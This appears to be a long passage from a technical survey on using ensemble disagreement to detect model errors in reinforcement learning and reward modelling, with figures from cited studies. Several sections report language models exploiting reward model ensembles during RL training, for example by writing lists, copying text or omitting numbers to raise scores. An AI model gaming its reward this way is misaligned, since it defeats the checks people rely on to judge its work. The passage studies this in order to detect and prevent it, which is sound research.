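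Models that share no weights can still make the same mistake if they are trained on the same wrong labels. *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (Gleave and Irving, 2022) describes an earlier project in which Ziegler and colleagues collected 60,000 comparisons between summaries of articles. The resulting system just copied the opening sentences. Ziegler and colleagues attributed this to time pressure on the labellers, who seem to have preferred copied text because they could quickly check its accuracy. Reward models trained on those comparisons would all give copied text high scores, however many there were.

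### What happens when the members share less

Gleave and Irving tested whether reward models built from one pretrained language model disagree where they are wrong. They gave each copy a new random output layer and then trained all its weights on comparisons of summaries. To measure errors against a known truth, they trained one model on the full set of human comparisons and used its predicted probabilities to generate the labels for the ensemble.

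The rank correlation between the ensemble's disagreement and its error was 0.25 with three members and highest, at 0.36, with 42. Lu and colleagues found correlations of about 0.6 to 0.8 for dynamics models trained from scratch, although the tasks and measures of error were different. Gleave and Irving also tried training next on the comparisons with the most disagreement, but this worked no better than picking comparisons at random. They suspected that the ensemble members were too similar because all of them started from the same pretrained model, but they did not vary the starting model.

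In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) pretrained the language model T5 five times from scratch, changing only the random seed, which sets the initial weights and the sample of text the model learns from. They then turned each of the five into a reward model five times, using a different seed each time. This produced 25 reward models for each task at each of three sizes, up to 3 billion parameters.

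On held-out comparisons, the 25 models were almost equally accurate. At the largest size, their accuracy on summaries of Reddit posts averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when one reward model picked the best of several new responses, models that shared its pretraining rated that response much more favourably than models with different pretraining did. In a choice among 16 responses, two models with different pretraining picked different ones more than half the time. Shared pretraining had therefore given the models common errors that ordinary held-out tests did not reveal.

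Eisenstein and colleagues then compared ensembles of five reward models. On the summarisation task, summaries chosen by a single large reward model beat those of the original language model 85.3% of the time on average. The figure was 87.3% for an ensemble with shared pretraining and 90% for one with different pretraining. A still larger reward model judged the summaries. It was trained on the same human comparisons, so it may have made some of the same mistakes. When the judge was a separate language model that had not been trained on those comparisons, different pretraining still did better on this task, but the two kinds of ensemble did not differ significantly on a dialogue task.

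Reinforcement learning gives a language model more opportunity to exploit a reward model than picking from a few samples does. In Eisenstein and colleagues' reinforcement learning runs, the judge's score sometimes fell while the training reward kept rising. This happened most often with single reward models, less often but still in many cases with ensembles whose members shared pretraining, and least often with ensembles whose members had different pretraining.

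Even the more varied ensembles missed some exploits completely. In the dialogue task, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected responses in the human comparisons were lists. After training against the ensemble, the language model wrote about half its responses as lists. Its summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length and copied much more from the original. When the reward was for factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and left out numbers, which is a safe way to avoid errors. All the reward models gave higher scores to the outputs with these changes. Giving the reward models different pretraining helped little on the factual task.

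Subtracting the ensemble's standard deviation from its mean score made little difference. It did slightly better than the mean alone for the smaller reward models on summaries, but the mean alone was usually the best method or close to it. This is expected from the formulas if the members share errors, because a penalty on disagreement does not correct errors that all the members make. The five pretrained models still shared an architecture, a source of text and human labels, and the experiment does not separate the effects of these three factors.

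### Do large networks disagree less?

Disagreement can also shrink for reasons unrelated to accuracy. *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (Kirsch, 2024) begins with a case in which each ensemble member is itself the average of M models. Averaging reduces each member's own error but not the error that all the models share. With ten members, σ = 10 and a correlation of 0.5 between single models, the formulas above show that raising M from 1 to 64 cuts the disagreement from 7.1 to 0.9, while the error of the overall mean only falls from 7.4 to 7.1.

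Kirsch observed such a collapse in disagreement by dividing 24 image classifiers into groups and averaging the predictions in each group. Larger groups disagreed less with each other, and their disagreement was slightly less useful for recognising unfamiliar images. Kirsch also proposed that a single wide network behaves like an average of smaller networks inside it. If so, disagreement in an ensemble of wide networks would collapse in the same way.

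In a test with ensembles of ten networks that recognised handwritten digits, widening the networks reduced their disagreement on both digits and unfamiliar images, such as pictures of clothing. Accuracy stayed about the same, and disagreement became slightly better for telling the two kinds of image apart. It was still higher on most unfamiliar images than on familiar ones, but an engineer who kept the threshold from a narrower network would miss the unfamiliar images because disagreement had fallen on them too. Fellaji and Pennerath, whom Kirsch cites, found that widening similar networks made detection worse when the networks learned from colour photographs instead of digits.

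Kirsch also cites a theory that all infinitely wide networks with the same architecture learn the same function. Ghasemipour and colleagues derive a result that contradicts this. Part of the initial weights' effect remains at infinite width, so the members' predictions still differ where data are missing. Gleave and Irving found that the correlation between disagreement and error rose modestly as their language reward models grew from 117 million to 1.3 billion parameters. Larger networks may need a lower disagreement threshold, but these results do not show that their disagreement stops being informative.

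### Search finds the errors that all members share

Because a penalty on disagreement spares the plans that every member overrates, a planner that searches widely will tend to choose one of them. Suppose one plan in 1,000 has such an error, large enough to put it ahead of every sound plan. The probability that N independent candidates include at least one of these plans is

1 − 0.999ᴺ

Suppose the models dangerously agree on one random plan in 1,000. The chance that a search includes at least one such plan is then 9.5% for 100 candidates, 63% for 1,000 and over 99.99% for 10,000. If the search includes such a plan, the planner chooses it. A planner that compared 1,000 candidates would therefore act on one in most of its searches, even though an engineer who tested the ensemble on random plans would rarely find one.

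Candidate plans are seldom independent in practice. A thousand small variations on one plan give the planner fewer chances to encounter a shared error than a thousand unrelated plans would. But many planners refine their best candidates over several rounds, or use the gradient of the score to improve them, and this can lead them to a shared error that random sampling would have missed.

A penalty on disagreement can even make a planner choose a bad plan that it would otherwise have rejected. Suppose a sound plan is worth 20, and the models score it at 20 on average with a standard deviation of 3. A second plan is worth only 5, but the models score it at 18 on average with a standard deviation of 0.5, because the models share most of the error. A planner that uses the mean picks the sound plan. Subtracting one standard deviation changes the scores to 17 and 17.5, so the planner picks the bad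 one. Subtracting any multiple of the standard deviation above 0.8 has the same effect.

Afrin and Shihab calculate how far search can inflate the score of the chosen candidate when the planner uses the ensemble mean. If v is the variance of the mean's error and there is no bias, the expected overstatement is at most

√(2v × ln N)

With five models, σ = 10 and 1,000 candidates, the limit is about 17 when the errors are independent and about 36 when their correlation is 0.9. As more models are added, the limit falls toward zero for independent errors but only to about 35 for correlated ones. The expected loss compared with the best available candidate can be up to twice these limits.

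The formula holds only if very large errors are no more common than in a normal distribution with variance v. A rare but huge shared error, like the one plan in 1,000 above, breaks this condition unless v is raised to allow for it. If the search uses earlier scores to decide what to try next, the condition must also hold at every step, given everything found so far. Afrin and Shihab warn that the condition can fail when a policy trains against the scores, which is usual for an agent that learns inside its own model.

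### Making the members differ

Data resampling is the easiest way to make ensemble members differ, and the evidence for it is weak. Gleave and Irving trained ensembles with and without it, giving each resampled member a random half of the comparisons. Resampling seemed to improve the correlation between disagreement and error slightly, but the difference was within the margin of error, and adding members helped more. Resampling can reduce errors that come from the accidents of a particular sample, though every resample of the hospital's records still lacks the same patients. In *Pessimism's Paradox*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) found that three resampled reward models disagreed more where exploitation did more damage, but they compared only three training settings and had no ensemble without resampling.

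Giving each member more weights of its own seems to help. *UMM-RM* (2025) cites a comparison of two kinds of reward-model ensembles built on a shared pretrained model. Ensembles whose members each had small trainable additions throughout the network resisted exploitation better than those whose members each had only their own output layer. Similarly, on the robot mazes, ensembles of completely separate value networks succeeded, while those that shared most of their weights usually failed.

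In small tests, randomised prior functions, such as Diaz-Bone and colleagues' fixed random waves, kept ensemble members' predictions different where data were missing. *RewardUQ* describes a related method that penalises each member for moving far from its own random starting weights. Each member then changes only as much as the data require, so the members' initial differences remain where data are missing. Neither method helps where the data are misleading. If thousands of copied summaries are wrongly labelled as good, training removes the members' random differences on such summaries, and they agree on the wrong answer.

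Varying the architecture diversifies the ensemble further, since the members may then generalise differently. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a language model on mathematical word problems, rewarding it with the average judgement of four language models from different families. Accuracy improved at first, but with longer training it fell while the reward kept rising, so the model had found answers that the four evaluators overrated on average. One of the four was the model in training, which may have made the reward easier to exploit. Because the reward was a plain average, the experiment does not show whether penalising disagreement would have helped.

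Afrin and Shihab did include such a penalty. They used five graders from three model families to choose among 32 answers to each of 120 math word problems. Averaging the five graders' scores led to a correct choice 10.0% of the time. Subtracting a penalty for disagreement gave 10.8%, as did using the lowest of the five scores. The best single grader reached 7.5%. None of these methods differed reliably from the plain average. The language model that wrote the answers solved only 3% of the problems, so the test could have missed a moderate benefit.

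In a separate test, four graders were worth an estimated 1.5 independent ones. By the formula for correlated models, this implies an average correlation of about 0.56, and adding more graders of the same kind would never make the group worth more than 1.8 independent graders. The estimate of 1.5 may be too low, because the reference was another learned grader, whose own errors can look like errors that the four share.

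Engineers can also train the members to differ, as EDAC does by pushing the gradients of its value functions apart. But extra disagreement is not always informative. Kirsch trained ten masks for a single wide network that recognised digits. Each mask kept a different part of the network's weights, and the ten masked networks still recognised the digits well. They disagreed almost as much as ten separately trained networks, but their combined predictions were worse at identifying unfamiliar images than the original network's uncertainty alone.

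Differences between ensemble members are more useful when they reflect something the data leave open. Pace and colleagues train each member to infer its own hidden variable from a recorded trajectory and use it to predict both the recorded choices and their value. The members differ in architecture and in prior assumptions about the hidden variable, but all must reproduce the records. In the hospital example, a member that includes no hidden factor could predict an 80% recovery rate if everyone takes drug A, while one that includes hidden differences in severity could predict 45%.

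Pace and colleagues call the variance between such members delphic uncertainty and separate it from the two familiar kinds:

total variance = aleatoric + epistemic + delphic

Unlimited data would remove epistemic uncertainty but not delphic uncertainty, which comes from not knowing how hidden factors affected the data. The agent subtracts a multiple of the delphic uncertainty from the value function's training targets, so it avoids actions whose apparent benefit could come from a hidden factor. This reportedly improved policies on a sepsis-treatment benchmark and with real health records. However, the method examines only some of the explanations that fit the data. If no ensemble member assumes the hidden factor that matters, the members can still agree on the wrong treatment.

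Sometimes engineers can remove the cause instead. Rezende and colleagues correct the forest model by adding a variable that lies between what the agent observes and what it does. Suppose the agent intends to hug teddy bears and run from grizzlies, but randomly does the opposite 10% of the time. A model that also receives the intention learns that a hug earns 1 when the agent intended to hug and −0.5 when it intended to run. Each intention occurs half the time, so the model correctly values always hugging at 0.25. This solution needs data that records the agent's intentions and includes some actions that went against them. Engineers can record the intentions of an agent they built, but they usually can't get them from a hospital's files.

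## How should the alarm be set, and what should the agent do when it sounds?

Even when an ensemble's members disagree when there is a mistake to catch, an engineer has to decide how much disagreement should trigger the alarm and how the agent should respond. These choices depend on each other because many false alarms are acceptable if the agent's response to each is minor, but not if it has to stop work or call a person.

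### Why disagreement has no natural scale

If an ensemble's predictions of a robot's position have a standard deviation of 0.02 in metres, the same predictions have a standard deviation of 20 in millimetres. A state usually combines quantities with different units, such as joint angles and speeds, so the engineer's choice of scale also affects which disagreements count most. Multiplying every reward by ten likewise multiplies the disagreement among value functions by ten.

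Dividing each disagreement by the dataset's average disagreement removes the units, but it doesn't determine how strong a penalty should be. Ni and colleagues added a penalty to their method NEUBAY, which normally has none, by subtracting λ times the rescaled disagreement from the imagined rewards. The table gives average scores, excluding datasets where NEUBAY scored zero.

| Benchmark | No penalty | λ = 0.04 | λ = 0.2 | λ = 1 | λ = 5 |
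|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D4RL robots (12 datasets) | 80.1 | 79.8 | 80.4 | 73.1 | 57.4 |
| NeoRL robots (9 datasets) | 64.7 | 61.5 | 59.8 | 58.3 | 42.5 |
| Adroit, handling objects (3 datasets) | 42.2 | 33.7 | 34.2 | 38.1 | 34.1 |
| AntMaze (4 datasets) | 43.2 | 5.0 | 3.2 | 4.2 | 12.0 |

A λ of 0.04 made almost no difference on the D4RL robots but ruined the agent's performance in the mazes. One likely reason is that λ still has to match the size of the rewards. In the mazes, the only reward is for reaching the goal. If that reward is 1 and γ = 0.99, a penalty of 0.04 at every step can add up to almost 4, so staying in familiar places may look better than reaching the goal. Some single datasets also gained much more than the average. With the right penalty, the score rose from 24.5 to 48.2 on hopper random and from 20.8 to 35.9 on a pen-handling task, but each needed a different λ.

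The best setting can also depend on what the agent meets after training. *Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares four policies that balance high predicted reward against low uncertainty differently. The most cautious policy earned the most reward when the task stayed the same, but the least cautious one did when the researchers changed the task's dynamics and rewards. They found the same reversal in four controlled settings with different tasks and data. The dataset was the same in both cases, so no calculation on it alone could have picked the right policy for each. To choose λ by results, an engineer has to train a policy for each value and test it in the real environment, as Yu and colleagues did for MOPO.

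### How many alarms are false?

A threshold can look accurate and still produce mostly false alarms if serious errors are rare. Suppose a planner considers 10,000 plans, of which 1% rest on a serious model error, and an alarm catches 90% of those plans but wrongly flags 5% of the others.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious error | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| No serious error | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
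| Total | 585 | 9,415 | 10,000 |

Only 90 of the 585 alarms in this example, or about 15%, are correct. The share was also low when Lu and colleagues looked for the largest 1% of model errors, where about a quarter of the alarms were correct.

Suppose that a higher threshold catches 60% of the bad plans and wrongly flags 1% of the sound ones. It raises 159 alarms, of which 38% are right, and misses 40 bad plans instead of 10. The lower threshold therefore catches 30 more bad plans but raises 396 more false alarms, so it is the better choice if missing one bad plan is worse than raising about 13 false alarms.

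With the lower threshold, about one in 940 of the plans that don't trigger the alarm is bad. The agent would face that risk if it picked one of these plans at random, but searching for the highest score can make the risk much greater.

### Conformal calibration

Conformal prediction is a statistical method for setting a threshold from held-out data without assuming that errors follow a normal distribution or any other particular shape. Upadhyay (2026), in *UNIQ*, applies it to an offline agent with an ensemble of value functions. UNIQ sets aside 20% of the recorded transitions for calibration. For each of these, it measures how far the ensemble's average value V is from its one-step target:

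residual = |r + γV(s′) − V(s)|

It then sets a threshold q above about 90% of the residuals. With 99 held-out transitions, q is the 90th smallest residual. If a new transition comes from the same source, its residual is equally likely to have any rank among the 100 residuals, so it has a 90% chance of being at most q. In general, with n held-out transitions and no ties, the chance is between 90% and 90% plus 1/(n + 1).

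UNIQ divides the ensemble's disagreement at each state by q. Multiplying every reward by ten would multiply both numbers by ten, leaving the ratio unchanged. The ratio controls how cautiously the agent estimates a state's value. UNIQ builds on IQL, which values a state somewhere between the average of its recorded actions and the best of them. UNIQ moves the value towards the best actions when the ratio is well below 1 and towards the average when it is well above 1.

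The 90% guarantee covers only the residuals, so Upadhyay describes dividing by q as a rescaling for the whole task rather than a guarantee for each state. In an appendix, Upadhyay also claims that disagreement exceeds q in at most 10% of states like those in the data, but the only argument given is that residuals and disagreement tend to be large in the same places. Like other small Bellman errors, a small residual doesn't imply that the value is correct.

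The guarantee also requires the new transitions to be exchangeable with the held-out ones, meaning nothing about their order or source sets them apart. A policy that behaves differently from the recorded one breaks this condition. Suppose 90% of a robot's held-out transitions are on flat ground, where 2% of residuals exceed the threshold, and 10% are on stairs, where 82% do. Overall, 10% of residuals exceed it, as intended. If the robot spends half its time on stairs under the new policy, 42% will exceed it. If the robot climbs a ladder that never appears in the data, the calibration gives no information about how often residuals will exceed the threshold there.

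Upadhyay mentions two possible remedies. An engineer could give more weight to held-out transitions that the new policy is likely to encounter, but this fails where there are none. The agent could instead adjust the threshold as it acts, raising the threshold after each residual that exceeds it and lowering it slightly after each one that doesn't. This requires real outcomes from the new policy, so it can't protect the agent's first attempts.

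Calibration did not remove the need for a penalty weight either. UNIQ also subtracts κ times the raw disagreement from the values in its training targets, and the best κ varied between datasets for the same robot. Raising κ from 0 to 1 increased the score on hopper medium from 45.4 to 54.9 but reduced it on hopper mixed from 58.1 to 13.7. Upadhyay therefore set κ to 0 for two of the nine datasets and 0.5 for the rest, reportedly choosing these values using only held-out data.

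The evidence that calibration helps is weak. The paper reports that removing it cut the score on hopper mixed from 59.3 to 16.1, but the calibrated run used κ = 0 and the uncalibrated run used κ = 1. With calibration and κ = 1, the score was 13.7, so κ seems to explain the difference. All these comparisons used one random seed. Over three seeds, the full method averaged 85.2 on the nine datasets, compared with published scores of 81.6 for IQL and 92.9 for EDAC, which needs an estimated ten times as much memory.

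### Penalise, shorten, stop or collect data

A penalty suits an alarm that is often wrong, because the agent may still choose a good plan after slightly lowering its score. However, it may also choose a bad plan if the predicted reward is high enough to outweigh the penalty.

Shortening a rollout after a false alarm loses only some imagined experience, but shortening any rollout makes the agent rely more on the value function, which is why NEUBAY did so badly when its rollouts ended early. Ni and colleagues normally set NEUBAY's threshold at the highest disagreement in the dataset, which needs no tuning. But a single odd transition could raise the threshold for every rollout, and in most of their datasets a few state-action pairs had far more disagreement than the rest.

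Stopping has bigger drawbacks. In training, MOReL's HALT state makes a wrongly flagged step look disastrous, so the agent may never learn a good route that passes through it. In the real world, stopping helps only if the agent can do it safely, which is usually true of a robot arm that can wait for help but not of a robot halfway through a jump.

Of these responses, only collecting data can correct the model. The agent has to try something it is unsure about, so this works only where failures are tolerable. It also misses errors the models agree on, unless the agent comes across them by chance.

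HiP3, proposed in *Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning*, uses new experience to choose how cautious to be. It trains a pool of policies offline, from bold to cautious, and keeps a few for use in the real environment. At each step it uses the current state to predict how much reward each policy would earn, adds a bonus where that prediction is uncertain, and follows the policy with the highest total. It also keeps training the policy it has just used.

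After 100,000 real steps on twelve tasks with changed dynamics and rewards, HiP3 averaged 77.3, while MBPO, which had no offline training, averaged 59.4. The pool of policies did better than a single policy on all twelve tasks. HiP3 used its most common policy only 42% of the time on average, which suggests that different states call for different amounts of caution. The method needs trial runs to decide which policies to keep. Choosing them from offline estimates instead lowered the average on four tasks from 82.1 to 78.4. Performance also drops at the start of the online phase, which would matter wherever early failures are dangerous.

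### Asking a person

When a failure would be too harmful to risk, the agent can ask a person for help before it acts. With the alarm in the example above, it would ask 585 questions to catch 90 bad plans, or 6.5 questions per bad plan. This is worthwhile if preventing a serious error justifies answering more than 6.5 questions and the person reliably recognises bad plans. However, because 85% of the questions would concern sound plans, the person may start to approve plans without checking them.

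*Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) presents a formal framework in which a learner must, for each input, either make an accurate prediction or answer "I don't know", after which it sees the outcome. The aim is to give this answer as rarely as possible without ever being wrong. The framework is intended for problems such as reinforcement learning, where the learner's choices affect which examples it sees.

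A simple learner of this kind starts with a list of every rule that could be true and crosses out any that the data contradict. It predicts only when all the remaining rules agree, and otherwise outputs "I don't know". With M rules, it does so at most M − 1 times, because the outcome it sees after each "I don't know" rules out at least one of them. This resembles an alarm based on ensemble disagreement, but here agreement guarantees a correct prediction, because the true rule is always among those remaining. An ensemble of ten networks is only a small sample of the models that fit the data, so its members can agree and still be wrong.

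A learner that must never be wrong can need to ask a very large number of questions. *The Utility of Abstaining in Binary Classification* (2015) gives the example of n yes-or-no features, where exactly one combination is positive. Until the learner has found it, any new combination might be the positive one, so in the worst case the learner has to see 2ⁿ − 1 examples before it is sure. With 20 features, that is 1,048,575 examples. A learner that is allowed to make mistakes can answer "no" every time and will be wrong only once.

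The proof also fails if the true rule is missing from the list. *Online Learning with Abstention* (2017) points out that the analysis of these frameworks assumes the list includes it. For example, if the learner considers only straight lines for the motor whose speed levels off above 10 volts, two exact readings at low voltages leave only one line. The learner then stops asking questions and confidently predicts too high a speed at 12 volts.

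Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, combine asking for help with pessimism. Their idealised agent has a list of world models and updates each one's probability from experience. It selects the most probable models until their combined probability reaches a chosen total, then judges a policy by its lowest expected reward under any of them.

Suppose four models have probabilities of 60%, 30%, 9% and 1%. A familiar policy earns 6 under all of them, while a new one earns 10 under the first two and 0 under the others. If the chosen total is 85%, the agent considers the first two models and prefers the new policy. If the total is 95%, it also considers the third model and prefers the familiar policy.

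Such an agent would explore very little on its own, so it sometimes hands control to a mentor, either a person or a policy known to be safe. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor, while the chance that it asks for help falls towards zero. They also prove that designers can make the agent pessimistic enough that, with a probability as close to 1 as they choose, it never causes an unprecedented event of up to a chosen level of complexity. The designers don't have to specify which events would be bad.

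This works because the list is meant to include models that predict very low reward. For an event that has never happened, one such model matches the real world up to the event and predicts no reward afterwards. Nothing the agent has seen contradicts this model, so if the agent is pessimistic enough to consider it, any policy that risks the event looks bad. An ordinary ensemble lacks this protection because networks trained on the same data are unlikely to include one that predicts disaster after an event missing from that data.

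The guarantees assume that the true model of the world is on the list. If it isn't, even the lowest of the agent's estimates may be too high. A list broad enough to make the assumption plausible would be too large to use. Cohen and Hutter say their agent is tractable only with very simple classes of models, and offer it as a guide for practical approximations.

### Planning for the average case

Pessimism can make an agent pass up better options that it knows little about, like the untried slot machine. The Bayesian alternative treats the models in an ensemble as possible versions of the environment and weighs them by their probability. If J(π, m) is the return of policy π under model m, the two approaches choose the policy that maximises

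pessimistic: lowest J(π, m) over all plausible models m

Bayesian: average J(π, m), weighted by the probability of each model

Suppose a bold policy earns 10 under 99 of 100 equally likely models but loses 500 under the last, while a safe policy earns 4 under all of them. A Bayesian agent picks the bold policy because it averages 4.9, while a pessimistic agent picks the safe one. The Bayesian choice is reasonable if the agent will face many such decisions and can absorb the loss, but much less reasonable if the loss would be permanent.

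NEUBAY implements the Bayesian approach by giving its 100 dynamics models equal weight. Unlike MOPO, it uses the same model throughout a rollout, so the policy can work out from the early steps which version of the environment it is in. The table compares its average scores with those of the best pessimistic method that uses a dynamics model.

| Benchmark | NEUBAY | Best pessimistic model-based method |
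|---|---|---|
| D4RL robots (12 datasets) | 80.1 | 83.6 (VIPO) |
| NeoRL robots (9 datasets) | 64.7 | 73.3 (VIPO) |
| Adroit (6 datasets) | 21.1 | 28.1 (MoMo) |
| AntMaze (6 datasets) | 28.8 | 64.9 (LEQ) |

NEUBAY is close to the best method on the D4RL robot tasks but far behind on the mazes. It set seven record scores, three of them by a statistically significant margin. Ni and colleagues tuned two settings for each dataset using returns from the real environment, as is common for the methods they compare.

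NEUBAY's results depend strongly on the data. It was among the best methods on 5 of 11 datasets from poor policies and on 5 of 7 from medium-quality policies with moderate coverage, but on only 3 of 15 medium-quality datasets with narrow coverage. On hopper medium, it scored 54.2, while the best method scored 110.8. Narrow data give the models little information about what happens outside the recorded behaviour, and Ni and colleagues suggest that their ensemble may not represent the possibilities left open by the data well.

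Adaptation explains only some of NEUBAY's success. A version given only the current state, which could not learn from earlier steps, scored 75.8 on the D4RL robots and 66.8 on the NeoRL robots, the latter slightly above the full agent's 64.7. But on the four mazes where the full agent averaged 43.2, this version scored 1.3. The Bayesian approach also doesn't solve the problem of shared errors. Ni and colleagues suggest bringing back uncertainty penalties where safety is critical.

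*Regularized Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Hybrid Bayesian Belief* (Lin, Wang and Zheng, 2026) proposes a compromise called PhyB. For each state and action, PhyB draws ten models and keeps the five that predict the least valuable next states. It then averages the five values, weighting each value q in proportion to exp(−q/λ), so that lower values count more.

For a smaller example, suppose that six models give values of 1.0, 1.3, 1.6, 2.0, 2.5 and 3.0, and the agent keeps the lowest three. With λ = 0.33, PhyB's default, the weights are about 64%, 26% and 10%, and their weighted average is 1.14, compared with a worst case of 1.0 and a plain average of 1.9 for all six. PhyB is also sensitive to scale. If every value were ten times as large, almost all the weight would fall on the lowest, and PhyB would become a worst-case method. In tests on twelve datasets, though, changing λ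 to 0.2 or 1.0 changed the scores by no more than about 5%.

PhyB used the same settings on all 18 of its D4RL datasets and averaged 91.0, against 88.2 for the best other method tested. On the twelve datasets it shares with NEUBAY, its published scores average 81.7, against NEUBAY's 80.1. PhyB did far better on hopper medium (109.4 against 54.2), while NEUBAY did better on walker2d medium (106.4 against 95.5) and walker2d random (34.1 against 23.5). Less caution also helped PhyB on three medium-expert datasets, where drawing five models and keeping them all gave higher scores than keeping the lowest five of twelve.

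PhyB is also meant to provide a lower bound on the real return. Lin and colleagues say that this bound is strict if the true dynamics are certain to be in the ensemble. But even then, their theorem allows the estimate to be too high by up to

λγ ln k / (1 − γ)

where k is the number of models kept. With γ = 0.99, λ = 0.33 and k = 5, that is about 53 units of return. The allowance disappears only if the agent relies on a single worst-case model, either because k is 1 or because λ shrinks to zero. Lin and colleagues expect the ensemble to contain a good enough model when the data have sufficient coverage, but an agent most needs a lower bound where coverage is poor.
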